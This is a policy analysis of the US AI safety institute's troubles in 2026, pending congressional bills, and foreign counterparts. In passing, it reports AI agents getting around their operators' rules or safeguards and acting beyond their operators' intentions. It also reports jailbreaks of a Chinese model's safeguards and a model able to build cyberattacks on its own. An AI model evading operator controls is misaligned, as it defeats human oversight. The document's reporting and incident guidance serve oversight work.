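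The agreements themselves seem to have survived. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, from July, compares a Chinese model with American models that run only on their developers' servers. The two institutes tested the American models with their outer layer of safeguards switched off, which normally requires the developer's help. So at least some American companies were still giving this kind of access, or had recently done so. In May the institute lost a public record of whom it worked with. NIST's news list, which runs to late November, has no entry for the announcement.

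### The June halt and what kept appearing

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and security. It told the treasury secretary, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to build a classified process for measuring how good advanced models are at hacking. These officials also decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model", and the NSA director decides when to share results with developers and researchers. Senator Ted Budd's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes these provisions and does not list the institute among the bodies running the process.

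Reports emerged about a week later that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while the government put the order into effect. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) names Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, among those who gave the instruction. The institute had completed more than 40 evaluations but published only a few. The article's summary mistakenly states that it had already published more than 40, which makes the loss look larger than it was.

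Budd, a Republican, wrote to object on June 30. He asked the government to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible" and work alongside the NSA. He addressed the letter to Cairncross and Kratsios, who both work for the president. He evidently thought that they, not Lutnick or NIST's director, decided what a NIST center could publish.

Of the four kinds of continuity, only freedom to report was lost in June, and only partly. CAISI published three assessments within about three months of the halt, all of Chinese models. It finished assessing Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on July 8 and published the results on July 17. The joint test of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 followed on July 23. An assessment of GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model, appeared on September 17, according to Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, a study by Anthropic.

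Officials may have lifted the pause for Chinese models after a few weeks, or they may have meant it to cover only American ones from the start. If it only ever covered American models, the public lost little, because CAISI was already publishing almost nothing devoted to them. The pause would still have blocked any report on the American models that alarmed the government that spring and summer. The Journal's sources did not make clear which was true, and the administration has not published the instruction.

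The reports that did appear were useful. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable downloadable model when it came out in June. Its general ability matched that of GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from December 2025, and its hacking ability matched that of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February 2026. The best downloadable Chinese model was therefore about six months behind the American frontier in general ability and four months behind in hacking, at least on CAISI's tests. The institute also found that GLM-5.2 would help build cyberattacks and refused fewer sensitive biology questions than American models, although it resisted hijacking somewhat better than other Chinese models.

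It helps that a government laboratory produces such findings. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same attacks failed against Anthropic's own protected models. The numbers may be accurate, but Anthropic sells a competing product, so a skeptical buyer has reason to want another opinion. Fasano and colleagues referred readers to CAISI's assessment, published twelve days earlier.

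CAISI published a count of Chinese Communist Party narratives for DeepSeek, but its published key findings on GLM-5.2 include no such count, and its Kimi K3 assessment covers only hacking. Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with the party, wrote to Lutnick about this on August 13. He cited press reports that CAISI had stopped publishing such findings and asked whether it would test future Chinese models for propaganda and censorship.

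Khanna also asked Lutnick to justify, by September 1, the loss of two directors, the removal of the agreements page and the block on assessment reports. His letter said the White House had ousted both Burns and Fall, although news reports said Fall had resigned. As the committee's senior minority member, Khanna couldn't issue a subpoena alone, so Lutnick was free to ignore the deadline. Still, within two months a Republican senator and a Democratic representative had complained about the institute's silence.

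The institute kept publishing guidance throughout. In October CAISSI, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test AI agents. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) covers what they call control incidents, in which an agent does something significant that nobody told it to do and gets around its operator's rules or safeguards. The practices start with preparation and monitoring, go on to shutting the agent down, checking its containment before restarting it and telling the government, and end with sharing information with the public. In November NIST released the institute's draft on measuring uplift.

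Guidance is easier to publish than an assessment because it names no company and reveals no weakness in a particular model. It also preserves some of the institute's influence, since other laboratories can follow its methods. But it is a poor substitute for test results when a hospital or bank has to choose a model this month. As of late November, the latest assessment on NIST's list was of GLM-5.3, in September.

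### A small part in the decisions on Mythos and Fable

The institute's hardest test in 2026 did not threaten its existence. In the spring, Anthropic announced Mythos, which Fasano and colleagues describe as the first model able to build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish on its own. The administration later imposed export controls on Mythos and on Fable, another Anthropic model, and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. These decisions concerned what frontier models can do, which the institute exists to evaluate.

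Transformer found that CAISI was only "peripherally involved". Fall reportedly received a briefing on the technical capabilities, and his office seems to have tested an Anthropic model days before it went offline. The Commerce Department formally decided to block the models, but Transformer reports that the outcome depended in practice on a struggle among people with access to the president, including Chief of Staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, former White House AI adviser David Sacks and several business leaders.

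The politics magazine's account draws on Politico's list of seven officials who took part in the first discussions of Mythos. The list included Lutnick and the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, but no one from NIST. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials the following Monday. Bessent and Wiles then pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on reopening access.

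All four kinds of continuity held during this episode. The institute existed, it had staff who could test the model, Anthropic was talking to it, and the decision didn't require a public report. The institute still had little effect on the outcome, since an office can keep everything it needs to produce good evidence without having any way to make anyone use it.

It is less certain whether CAISI's evidence was good enough. Transformer compared the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published alongside GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable. They list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none from CAISI. CAISI may have found less, as one might expect from its smaller staff. But developers decide what to include, and CAISI gives them its findings in confidence, so the documents may omit some of those findings.

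When the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws, it did not name CAISI among the agencies developing it, according to PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months*. But Transformer cites reports that CAISI would have a "crucial" part in the voluntary standards for AI models that the White House was preparing, and two people familiar with CAISI's work said it was still testing frontier models as before.

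### From "artificial" to "super"

The second renaming followed Trump's instruction to federal agencies in late September 2026 to say "super intelligence", and had little to do with the institute. His stated reason was that AI had a branding problem, according to *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (Morales, 2026). NIST complied quickly. Its general page on the subject dates from 2017 but now has the title *Super intelligence* (NIST, 2017), and the agency last changed it on September 30. The NSA's counterpart office became the Super Intelligence Security Center.

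The 2025 change came with criticism of the institute's past and a new set of priorities, whereas this one only added a word to the name. Apart from that word, the task list on NIST's page for CAISSI differs from the 2025 version only in replacing the Information Technology Laboratory, the institute's partner on standards, with the less specific "NIST staff". The edit could reflect an internal reorganization or just an effort to shorten the text. The October guidance on incidents and the November draft on uplift both appeared under the new name, so none of the four kinds of continuity visibly suffered.

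Trump's announcement of a Super Intelligence Force that same week may matter more. He announced it on October 4 after meeting with the heads of the largest AI companies, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* describes its job as coordinating federal work on AI and dealing with industry and the public. CAISSI's page still describes the institute as industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing. A company with a question about a new model can now go to either body, and the new force is closer to the president.

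### Reporting informally to the White House

The Associated Press account that ABC News published on November 8 describes the institute's new link to the White House as an informal request. Its two sources, both former government officials, spoke anonymously because they feared repercussions for current staff.

The White House did not answer specific questions from the Associated Press (AP) about the institute. It said in a statement that Trump had formally established the Super Intelligence Force, had commissioned his council of science advisers to report on risks, and would ensure continued American leadership. The statement neither confirmed nor denied the new reporting line. Critics quoted by the AP feared political interference with findings, while others thought the institute might gain prominence and money.

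No law makes CAISSI independent, although ABC News calls it "an independent division of the Commerce Department". The commerce secretary can direct its work, the president can direct the secretary, and no statute protects its head from dismissal or its reports from editing. An informal request to talk to the White House therefore breaks no rule that applies to the institute. The institute's legal existence within NIST is unchanged, and there is no sign that developers or foreign institutes have withdrawn from their agreements because of the request.

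The institute's freedom to report is again its weak point. The change reported in November also looks less sudden given the events of the spring. The Information reported that Lutnick invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the institute around April, the month the White House reportedly had Burns removed. In June, Cairncross was reportedly among the officials who halted the assessments, and Budd sent his complaint to Cairncross and Kratsios. If these accounts are right, White House officials had been making some of the institute's most important decisions for about half a year before anyone described its staff as reporting to the White House.

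If a commerce secretary moved the institute out of NIST, Congress would notice because staff and money would have to be reassigned. An informal request to keep a White House office updated may leave no written record. The next secretary could end that arrangement with a phone call, but until then, a member of Congress trying to learn who stopped a report may find NIST's name on every document.

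## Would an act of Congress secure the institute?

An act of Congress would make the institute harder to close. It would do less to solve the problems of 2026, because the bills now in Congress would not change who controls the director's job, the release of test results or the annual budget.

The *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), or H.R. 9363, has gone furthest. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced it on June 18 with four colleagues, including Brian Babin, the Republican chair of the House Science Committee, and Valerie Foushee, a Democrat. The committee approved it 29 to 0 a week later, according to the committee's *Opening Statement*.

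Before that vote, members replaced the bill's text with the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), dated June 22, and added three amendments. Those three assign the institute work on standards for AI agents, research into how models reach their outputs, and trends in AI systems doing AI research by themselves.

### What the committee approved

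The commerce secretary would have 60 days after enactment to set up a Center for AI Security and Innovation inside NIST. This clause would do the most to secure the institute in law, because a later secretary could not close the center or move it out of NIST without another act of Congress. The secretary could study moving the center elsewhere in the department or making it a separate agency there, but would have to send any such study to Congress.

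The bill has no clause transferring the present institute's staff, contracts or agreements to the new center. NIST could presumably carry them over, because they depend on its own powers. But a secretary who wanted a different kind of institute could still start over with new staff.

The secretary, acting through NIST's head, would have three months from enactment to appoint the first director. No deadline would apply to later vacancies, so the secretary could leave them open indefinitely. The director would need relevant experience but not Senate confirmation, and would have no fixed term or protection from dismissal.

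Testing would stay voluntary for developers. The director would have to create a process for signing agreements with them, covering classified or unclassified tests of risks such as cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The director would also have to evaluate models from the United States and from "foreign adversaries", which in American law means China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Testing only Chinese models would therefore not meet this requirement, but the institute would still need the developer's consent to test an unreleased American model.

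These duties would apply mainly to "covered" AI systems. The director would have 180 days to define that term and would have to coordinate with the White House science office, the director of national intelligence and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. Officials outside NIST would therefore have a say in what the institute tests.

Developers would gain most from the confidentiality clause. The public could not use freedom-of-information requests to obtain what developers share with the director, and the director could not publish it without the developers' consent. No federal, state, local or tribal government could use the information to regulate the activity it concerns. The institute's present agreements with developers have no such protection in statute.

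That clause could also prevent the Commerce Department from using what a developer told the institute about a dangerous capability when it considers export controls like those on Mythos. The wording doesn't make clear whether the institute's own test results count as information from the developer, and a company facing restrictions would have an incentive to argue that they do.

The director would get a seat in any interagency process on AI policy that the president's offices convene, and could send assessments straight to the National Security Council and the White House science office. The seat would help in a formal process, but not when a few people with access to the president decide among themselves, as reportedly happened with Mythos and Fable.

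Under the bill, the director "may" publish evaluations, and any publication should follow NIST's internal review procedures as far as the director finds practical. The director may also share information, collaborate and exchange staff with similar institutes abroad, except those in adversary countries. The bill gives the director no regulatory or enforcement power.

The secretary could hire up to 15 technical experts outside the usual civil service rules and pay them as much as the vice president earns, with no limit on the number of ordinary staff. The bill authorizes $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 through 2032, or $120 million in all, but the section expires five years after enactment. If the president signed the bill in January 2027, the center would lose its legal basis in January 2032, about three months into the last fiscal year of authorized funding.

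Expiry wouldn't necessarily close the institute, since a secretary could keep it running under NIST's powers, as secretaries do now. But the confidentiality clause would expire too, so a developer deciding in 2031 whether to share an unreleased model would want to know what would protect its information the following year.

### What changed after the June 16 draft

The U.S. House of Representatives' June 16 draft of the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) already contained the $20 million, the cap on experts, the five-year limit and the permission to work with foreign institutes. The draft came about a week after the Journal's story about the halt to CAISI's public reports, but it made publishing evaluations optional, and the approved text does not require the institute to publish any either.

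The committee's substitute is weaker than the draft on guidance. The draft required the director to publish standards, guidelines and best practices after consulting developers. The substitute dropped that duty and left the director to support NIST's laboratories in developing them. The committee may have wanted to avoid having two publishers inside one agency, which would be sensible. But guidance is what the institute managed to keep publishing throughout 2026, and the draft would have given that work a basis in law.

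The substitute adds a reference to NIST's internal review. It might help a director who wanted to publish, because a report that had passed NIST's normal checks would be harder to hold back on grounds of quality. But the clause sets no deadline and doesn't prevent other officials from asking for their own review.

The draft also focused on "covered frontier systems", which the director would have defined without the other agencies. The substitute covers systems with implications for national or economic security, whether or not they are at the frontier. This is probably an improvement, since a small model built to design toxins could matter more than a large one that writes advertisements.

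Another change would bar the institute from signing testing agreements with organizations located in adversary countries. This would make little difference to its work on Chinese models, because it can download most of them. Under the substitute, the director would also seek advice from small businesses, academics and nonprofits. The draft required the center to "ensure" American leadership in AI, but the substitute only requires it to support activities toward that end, which is more reasonable for a small laboratory.

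### Other bills that would establish the institute

Obernolte had already tried a larger approach. By June 2, he and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, which would establish the center under the commerce secretary without naming NIST as its host. MeriTalk traces his plan to write the institute into law to recommendations from a bipartisan House task force on AI that he co-led in the previous Congress.

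The draft would also make the institute something close to a regulator. Large developers would have to hire private auditors, called independent verification organizations, to check how they manage catastrophic risks. The institute would license these auditors, read their reports and refer violations to the attorney general. Fines for breaking the transparency rules could reach $1 million a day, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office.

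The draft gives the director 27 duties, including listing occupations that need AI training and examining how the government could use AI against fraud. Its $100 million a year would have to cover the auditing system and incident reports as well as testing. The extra money for evaluations would therefore be less than the difference between that sum and the $20 million in H.R. 9363.

Senators Todd Young and Maria Cantwell introduced the Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act in February 2026. Obernolte and Trahan's draft borrowed from that bill, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Supporters quoted in *Future of AI Innovation* (2026), from Senator Young's office, welcomed the Senate bill's plans for shared test facilities and international alliances. The table's last column relies on these two sources, which leave some points open.

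| Point | AI Security and Innovation Act, as approved | Great American AI Act draft | Future of AI Innovation Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host | NIST | Commerce Department, with NIST not named | NIST |
| Who appoints the director | Commerce secretary, acting through NIST's head | Commerce secretary | Commerce secretary |
| Models to evaluate | American and adversaries' | American and foreign competitors' | American and competitors' |
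| Publication | Evaluations optional | Must publish summaries of private audits; no rule on the institute's own evaluations | – |
| Specially paid experts | Up to 15 | No cap | – |
| Foreign institutes | May cooperate, except with adversaries' | Must coordinate with counterparts | Aims at alliances on standards and research |
| Power over companies | None | Licenses auditors, charges fees, refers violations | Voluntary standards |
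| Authorized money | $20 million a year, 2027–32 | $100 million a year, 2027–29, plus fees | – |
| Expiry | After 5 years | After 3 years | – |

The draft and H.R. 9363 have nearly the same clauses on confidentiality and on the director's access to the White House. Another House bill, H.R. 8516, appears to be the American Leadership in AI Act. According to Bill Sponsor, a website that reproduces bills, the first substantive section of H.R. 8516 concerns the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and amends the same 2020 AI law as the other House texts. The rest of the bill ranges from school lessons on AI to cybersecurity training. H.R. 9363 has a better chance of passing on its own because members would have to agree on much less.

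### A bill that creates a different office

In July Obernolte and Trahan turned part of their draft into the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925. The bill keeps the private auditors and the reporting rules but gives the work to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security, whom the secretary would appoint. This official would have 180 days to write rules on developers' risk plans and on licensing auditors. Licensed auditors would assess only "very large" developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years.

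*FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Representative Trahan's office, calls the under secretary's power to make rules "narrow". But *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the bill also lets the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model in an emergency after consulting the under secretary. That is far more power than anyone at the institute has ever had.

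The bill never mentions CAISI, which the post describes as another sign that the government is sidelining the institute. The June draft gave the institute an authorized budget and special hiring powers, but the new office would have neither. The post is persuasive that the new office would be weak, since a newly appointed official with no staff would struggle to write several sets of technical rules in six months.

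A more ordinary possible explanation for the institute's absence is that the sponsors may have split one large proposal in two. By July the Science Committee had already approved a separate bill to establish the institute, and Obernolte sponsors both that bill and the new one. According to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Representative Obernolte's office, the sponsors developed the new bill as part of the Great American AI Act framework.

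If both bills passed, the institute could keep testing models without having to punish their developers, which might help it keep the developers' trust. If only the FRONTIER Act passed, the law would require the Commerce Department to run the new office but not to keep the institute. A secretary short of people who understand advanced models might then move the institute's staff to the new office.

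### Would these texts have prevented the shocks of 2025 and 2026?

The name changes are the easiest case. H.R. 9363 and the Obernolte-Trahan draft would each put a name into law, which neither a secretary nor a president could legally change by announcement. But an administration can still use a different name in practice. For example, NIST's briefing in March called the Department of Defense the Department of War, while the bills still refer to the secretary of defense. H.R. 9363 would also give the institute its fourth name since 2023, although the initials would go back to CAISI.

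A statute would have more effect on the new priorities that came with the 2025 renaming. A secretary could still prefer work on Chinese models, but could not lawfully drop American models from the institute's duties. The FRONTIER Act would not have affected the renaming or the priorities, because it leaves the institute out.

None of the texts would have prevented the removal of Collin Burns, which the White House reportedly ordered within days of his selection. H.R. 9363 would require the director to have relevant experience, which Burns had, but it would let the secretary dismiss a qualified director for any reason or none. The Great American AI Act draft does not require experience. Under the Senate bill, according to DLA Piper, the secretary would also choose the director. The appointment deadlines in the two House texts apply only when the center is new, so they would not have shortened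 the long vacancy after Chris Fall resigned.

The halt to public assessments is a closer call, but H.R. 9363 would probably have made it more awkward without preventing it. The bill names the director as the person who decides whether to publish. A director willing to resist could tell White House officials that Congress had not given them that decision, an argument nobody at the institute had before June. A senator investigating the halt could also ask why the director had not made the decision. But the director would still work for a secretary who could dismiss them, and could publish nothing for five years without breaking the law.

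The Great American AI Act draft would have required the institute to publish periodic summaries of what private auditors found, which would give the public some regular information about American developers. But it wouldn't have forced the release of CAISI's own tests, which the officials reportedly stopped.

The reported practice of staff informally answering to a White House office would also have remained legal. H.R. 9363 would make contact with the White House more routine, because it requires the director to consult the White House science office and permits direct submissions to it. The annual report to Congress might help, since it must include information on those consultations and would at least give Congress a document to ask about. But an official trying to influence a test result would be unlikely to describe the conversation as a consultation.

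Special pay might have helped the institute keep staff. The LessWrong post mentions that Paul Christiano, the institute's head of AI safety, has left. It gives no reason, and a higher salary may not have kept him. But special pay would at least narrow the pay gap for other specialists who could earn far more at a developer. A cap of 15 appointments would be enough for one or two strong teams, but NIST's statute already allows it up to 15 such appointments, so the new authority adds less than it appears to. Obernolte offered an amendment in committee to lift the cap, then withdrew it.

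### Why $20 million in a bill may not be $20 million

Congress funds programs in two steps. An authorization, such as the clause in H.R. 9363, permits spending up to a certain sum. The money comes only when the appropriations committees put it in a spending bill and Congress passes that bill. Appropriators can provide all, some or none of the authorized amount, and they decide again each year.

Authorization and funding are only loosely connected. Congress has never authorized the institute but appropriated up to $10 million for it for fiscal 2026, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports. Even that appropriation set only a maximum. If H.R. 9363 became law and appropriators repeated last year's figure, the institute would have a secure legal basis but the same budget.

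The politics of the two decisions also differ. The Science Committee approved the institute unanimously. House appropriators voted 32 to 28, along party lines, for the fiscal 2027 bill that funds the Commerce Department and cuts climate research and other science programs, according to E&E News' *House panel OKs funding bill with NOAA, science cuts*. Members who support the institute still have to weigh its funding against other programs, such as weather satellites and police grants.

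Nobody on the Science Committee seems to have thought $20 million was generous. Obernolte called it "insufficient" and offered an amendment for $100 million a year. He withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know the right figure but it would be clearer before a floor vote. Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, also offered and withdrew an amendment on appropriations and the repayment of loans, perhaps with the institute's technology loan in mind. In *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup*, Babin said it was important to fund the center adequately. Roll Call also quotes him warning that the amount should not endanger the bill.

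At a guess of $250,000 per employee, $20 million would pay for about 80 people and no computing, while $100 million would pay for about 400. The $20 million also stays flat for six years. With inflation at 3%, its value in the last year would be

$$\frac{\$20\ \text{million}}{1.03^5}\approx \$17.3\ \text{million}$$

in 2027 dollars. The Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group that supports the Senate bill, puts UK AISI's staff and funding at ten times the American level. Transformer's estimate for staff is much lower, but a doubled budget would leave the US institute well behind on funding by either the trade group's figure or ABC News's.

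An authorization still has some value. It gives the institute's supporters a funding figure to cite and lets them answer the objection that Congress never approved the program. That can help an agency defend a small budget item in a tight year.

Only the Great American AI Act draft would let the institute charge auditors and large developers fees to recover its costs and spend the proceeds without a further vote in Congress. That income would be steadier than an annual appropriation, but the director would first have to set the fees through a formal rule. Part of the institute's budget would then come from the companies it tests, so it would need firm rules to keep those that pay large fees from expecting favors.

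### Permission to cooperate abroad

The international clause in H.R. 9363 uses the word "may", so it would allow the institute to work with its counterparts abroad but wouldn't require it. NIST can already work with foreign laboratories under its general powers. The bill would remove doubts about whether the institute itself can exchange information and staff with its counterparts. The director still wouldn't have to take part in joint tests, attend meetings or answer messages from them. Because the work would be optional, it would also be easy to cut when money is short.

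The exception for adversaries would not affect the institute's present partners, since none of the four adversary countries belongs to the Network. The new permission would not cover work with those countries' institutes, but the exception doesn't expressly forbid such work. An American official would probably treat the exception as a ban anyway.

Under Obernolte and Trahan's draft, the director "shall" coordinate with counterpart institutions abroad and support joint work with allies on red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). Ignoring every foreign institute would breach this duty, but the draft sets no minimum, so a single conference call might count as coordination. The duty would also be hard to enforce in court, so its effect would depend on whether members of Congress kept asking about it.

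The confidentiality clause creates a problem for cooperation that neither House text solves. It bars American governments at every level from using a developer's information for regulation, but not foreign ones. If the institute passed a developer's technical details to a peer institute in a country that regulates AI, that country's authorities could use them without violating the American law. A developer that noticed this would probably ask the institute to promise not to share its details, and the permission to exchange information would then be of little use for unreleased models.

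### Where the bills stand

AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), a record of the bill's progress from June, lists the committee vote of June 25 as the last step for H.R. 9363. Committee approval only makes a bill ready for the full House. The House and Senate would still have to pass the same text, and the president would have to sign it. The latest known step for the Senate's own bill is its introduction in February. The Great American AI Act remains a discussion draft, part of which became the FRONTIER Act.

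The House referred the FRONTIER Act to its Energy and Commerce Committee and its Science Committee on July 23. LegiScan's *US HB9925* still listed it as pending before Energy and Commerce in September. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that one cosponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, had pressed for a committee vote that month and for new language on containing AI systems, after an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face.

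All of these bills will lapse if they have not passed by January 3, 2027, when this Congress ends. Sponsors can reintroduce the same text, as Young and Cantwell did with theirs, but the 29–0 vote would not carry over.

That leaves the annual defense bill, which passes nearly every year and often includes unrelated measures. The 2020 law that the House bills would amend was part of a defense bill. This year's is the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), and its December 8 text refers to a joint explanatory statement, which usually accompanies a compromise between the House and Senate. The bill already includes a water projects bill and a forestry bill, but neither its procurement title nor its research title lists a section on the institute. A more likely place is Division I, "Other Matters", but it remains unsettled whether that division includes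 any version of the institute's bill.

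## Should the institute stay in NIST?

The institute should probably stay in NIST, although the usual reasons for keeping it there are weaker than they look. NIST did not protect the institute from the White House in 2026, and other governments have built capable testing teams outside their measurement agencies. But a new host would answer to the same president, and a move would risk losing the staff, agreements and foreign contacts the institute still has after 2026. The choice is harder if Congress makes testing compulsory, because someone would then have to enforce it.

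### Who wants it where

The House Science Committee chose NIST when it approved H.R. 9363, and several outside groups agree. In endorsements that Senator Young's office released in February 2026, the Software & Information Industry Association called NIST "uniquely positioned" to develop AI guidance and benchmarks. SeedAI, a nonprofit, welcomed the idea of an institute at NIST with test facilities shared among NIST, the Energy Department and the National Science Foundation. The association represents software companies, which have an obvious interest in placing the institute in an agency that can't fine them.

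Obernolte and Trahan's June draft would move the institute out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a memo from the think tank IAPS published by the Federation of American Scientists, also favors Commerce but proposes a far larger body, "CAISI+". CAISI+ would have separate divisions for evaluations, emergencies and research, have its own high-security computers, and advise the president directly in a crisis. The memo estimates that it would cost $155–275 million to set up and $67–155 million a year to run.

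The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes a variation in which Commerce would sponsor a federally funded research and development center, a laboratory that a nonprofit, university or company runs for the government under a long contract. Such centers can usually hire faster and pay more than the civil service. NIST already sponsors one for cybersecurity, so this plan wouldn't require the institute to leave NIST.

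Two people who knew of the House Science Committee's discussions told Transformer that members had considered housing the institute in the Department of Energy, War or State. Energy also has support in the Senate, where Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. The bill would create a testing program at the Energy Department and require developers of the most advanced models to take part.

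A White House official said that coordination problems with the Commerce Department showed why the institute's leaders should be closer to the White House's decisions on AI, according to the report that Reuters relayed in October.

The last option is to leave much of the testing to private evaluators. Obernolte and Trahan propose that the government license them. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditing firms, collect fees from companies that opt in, and assign an auditor to each job so that developers could not choose their own.

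The administration is considering a looser arrangement. Daws (2026) reports in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and Trump's AI coordinator, may let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organization for safety and security standards. The securities industry has such a body, but a federal regulator with real powers supervises it. ABC News reported in November that the administration had not said how it would monitor the AI companies' voluntary safety pact.

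### Where other governments put theirs

Eight other members of the Network offer some evidence about where to host an institute. Most of the table's staff and budget figures for countries other than the UK date from around each body's founding, so they indicate its rough scale rather than its current size. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Institute | Host | Legal basis | Staff | Budget | Powers over developers |
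|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Government decision | Over 100 technical staff | £60 million a year to 2029/30, plus £120 million announced in October 2026 | None |
| Japan | Information-technology Promotion Agency, a government-backed body | Government decision | – | – | None |
| South Korea | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, which the state funds | AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026 | About 30 planned | – | None; the science ministry enforces the act |
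| Singapore | Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University | Government decision | – | S$50 million to start the center | None |
| Canada | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | Government decision | – | C$50 million over five years | None |
| France | The prime minister's defense and security secretariat, with the economy ministry | Government decision | Members' own staff | – | None |
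| Australia | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | Government decision | – | A$29.9 million announced | None |
| EU AI Office | European Commission | Commission decision and the AI Act | Over 125 | – | Can demand information, test models, restrict them and seek fines |

Unlike the United States, none of these governments placed its AI institute in its national measurement agency. Several still connect the two, so testers can evidently work with metrologists without reporting to them. France's institute is a partnership of existing bodies, including the national metrology laboratory. Canada's institute draws on the National Research Council, which maintains the country's measurement standards. Britain funds UK AISI and its National Measurement System from the same departmental research budget.

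Seven of the eight institutes also lack legal power and depend on developers' cooperation, much as the US institute does. South Korea has written its institute into law without making it a regulator, which is close to what H.R. 9363 would do for the US institute.

### How the UK built a stronger institute

UK AISI began in 2023 as a taskforce whose chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, reported directly to the prime minister. It became the AI Safety Institute that November and changed "Safety" to "Security" in February 2025, four months before the American institute also dropped "Safety" from its name. A minister told the House of Commons that the new name better described what the team had always done. According to Parallel Parliament's *Monday 24th February 2025* (2025), the minister listed the institute's concerns as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child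 sexual abuse, and said that other parts of the department dealt with bias.

The UK institute has no more legal power than its American counterpart. SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* notes that the government elected in 2024 promised to give the institute a basis in statute. Two years later, members of Parliament still found no legislative framework for the most advanced AI. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) attributes the institute's work so far to voluntary cooperation and the institute's ability to attract talent. It warns that cooperation does not guarantee access to new models or disclosure of incidents.

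The AI Security Institute attracts talent partly through its leaders. It says that they have led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and that it has priority access to government computing worth more than £1 billion. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, also advises the prime minister on AI. Transformer reported that a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, became interim director in September 2025. With people like these, the institute can get its views heard without a formal seat at meetings.

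The 2025–26 annual report of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) credits UK AISI with testing more than 30 of the most advanced models. DSIT also describes Inspect, the institute's free software for building and running tests, as an international reference point. A department's praise for its own institute is weak evidence, but OpenAI and Anthropic have credited UK AISI with finding vulnerabilities, which supports DSIT's assessment.

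The AI Security Institute's influence showed most clearly in late November 2026. In de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, written on November 29, the institute's directors warned, with much uncertainty, that AI's abilities could grow faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. The next day, Burnham read parts of the letter to a committee of MPs, promised to publish it that afternoon, and proposed four principles for international talks: human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and using AI for good. He said that the intervention came partly from the institute, according to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*.

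No American official has done anything like this with the US institute's findings, and Americans still don't know what Chris Fall's team told the White House about Mythos. The British public could read the advice almost as soon as the prime minister received it. UK AISI has also been open about its own failures. In *Artificial intelligence update*, a September 2026 statement to Parliament, AI minister Kanishka Narayan included UK AISI among the organizations that had reported agents going beyond their operators' intentions.

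British influence has limits. Burnham's principles are not law, and the MPs' committee listed ten gaps in the country's protections, including the lack of any power to stop a release. Most leading developers are American or Chinese, so they are outside British jurisdiction. UK AISI can persuade its government more easily than the US institute can persuade the US government, but the British government has less control over the companies.

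The department that houses UK AISI may be changing. The institute's website still places it in DSIT, but Parliament now has a committee for a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. If the institute has moved there, its new department has much the same duty to promote business that critics dislike in the Commerce Department.

### Six, eight or ten times the money?

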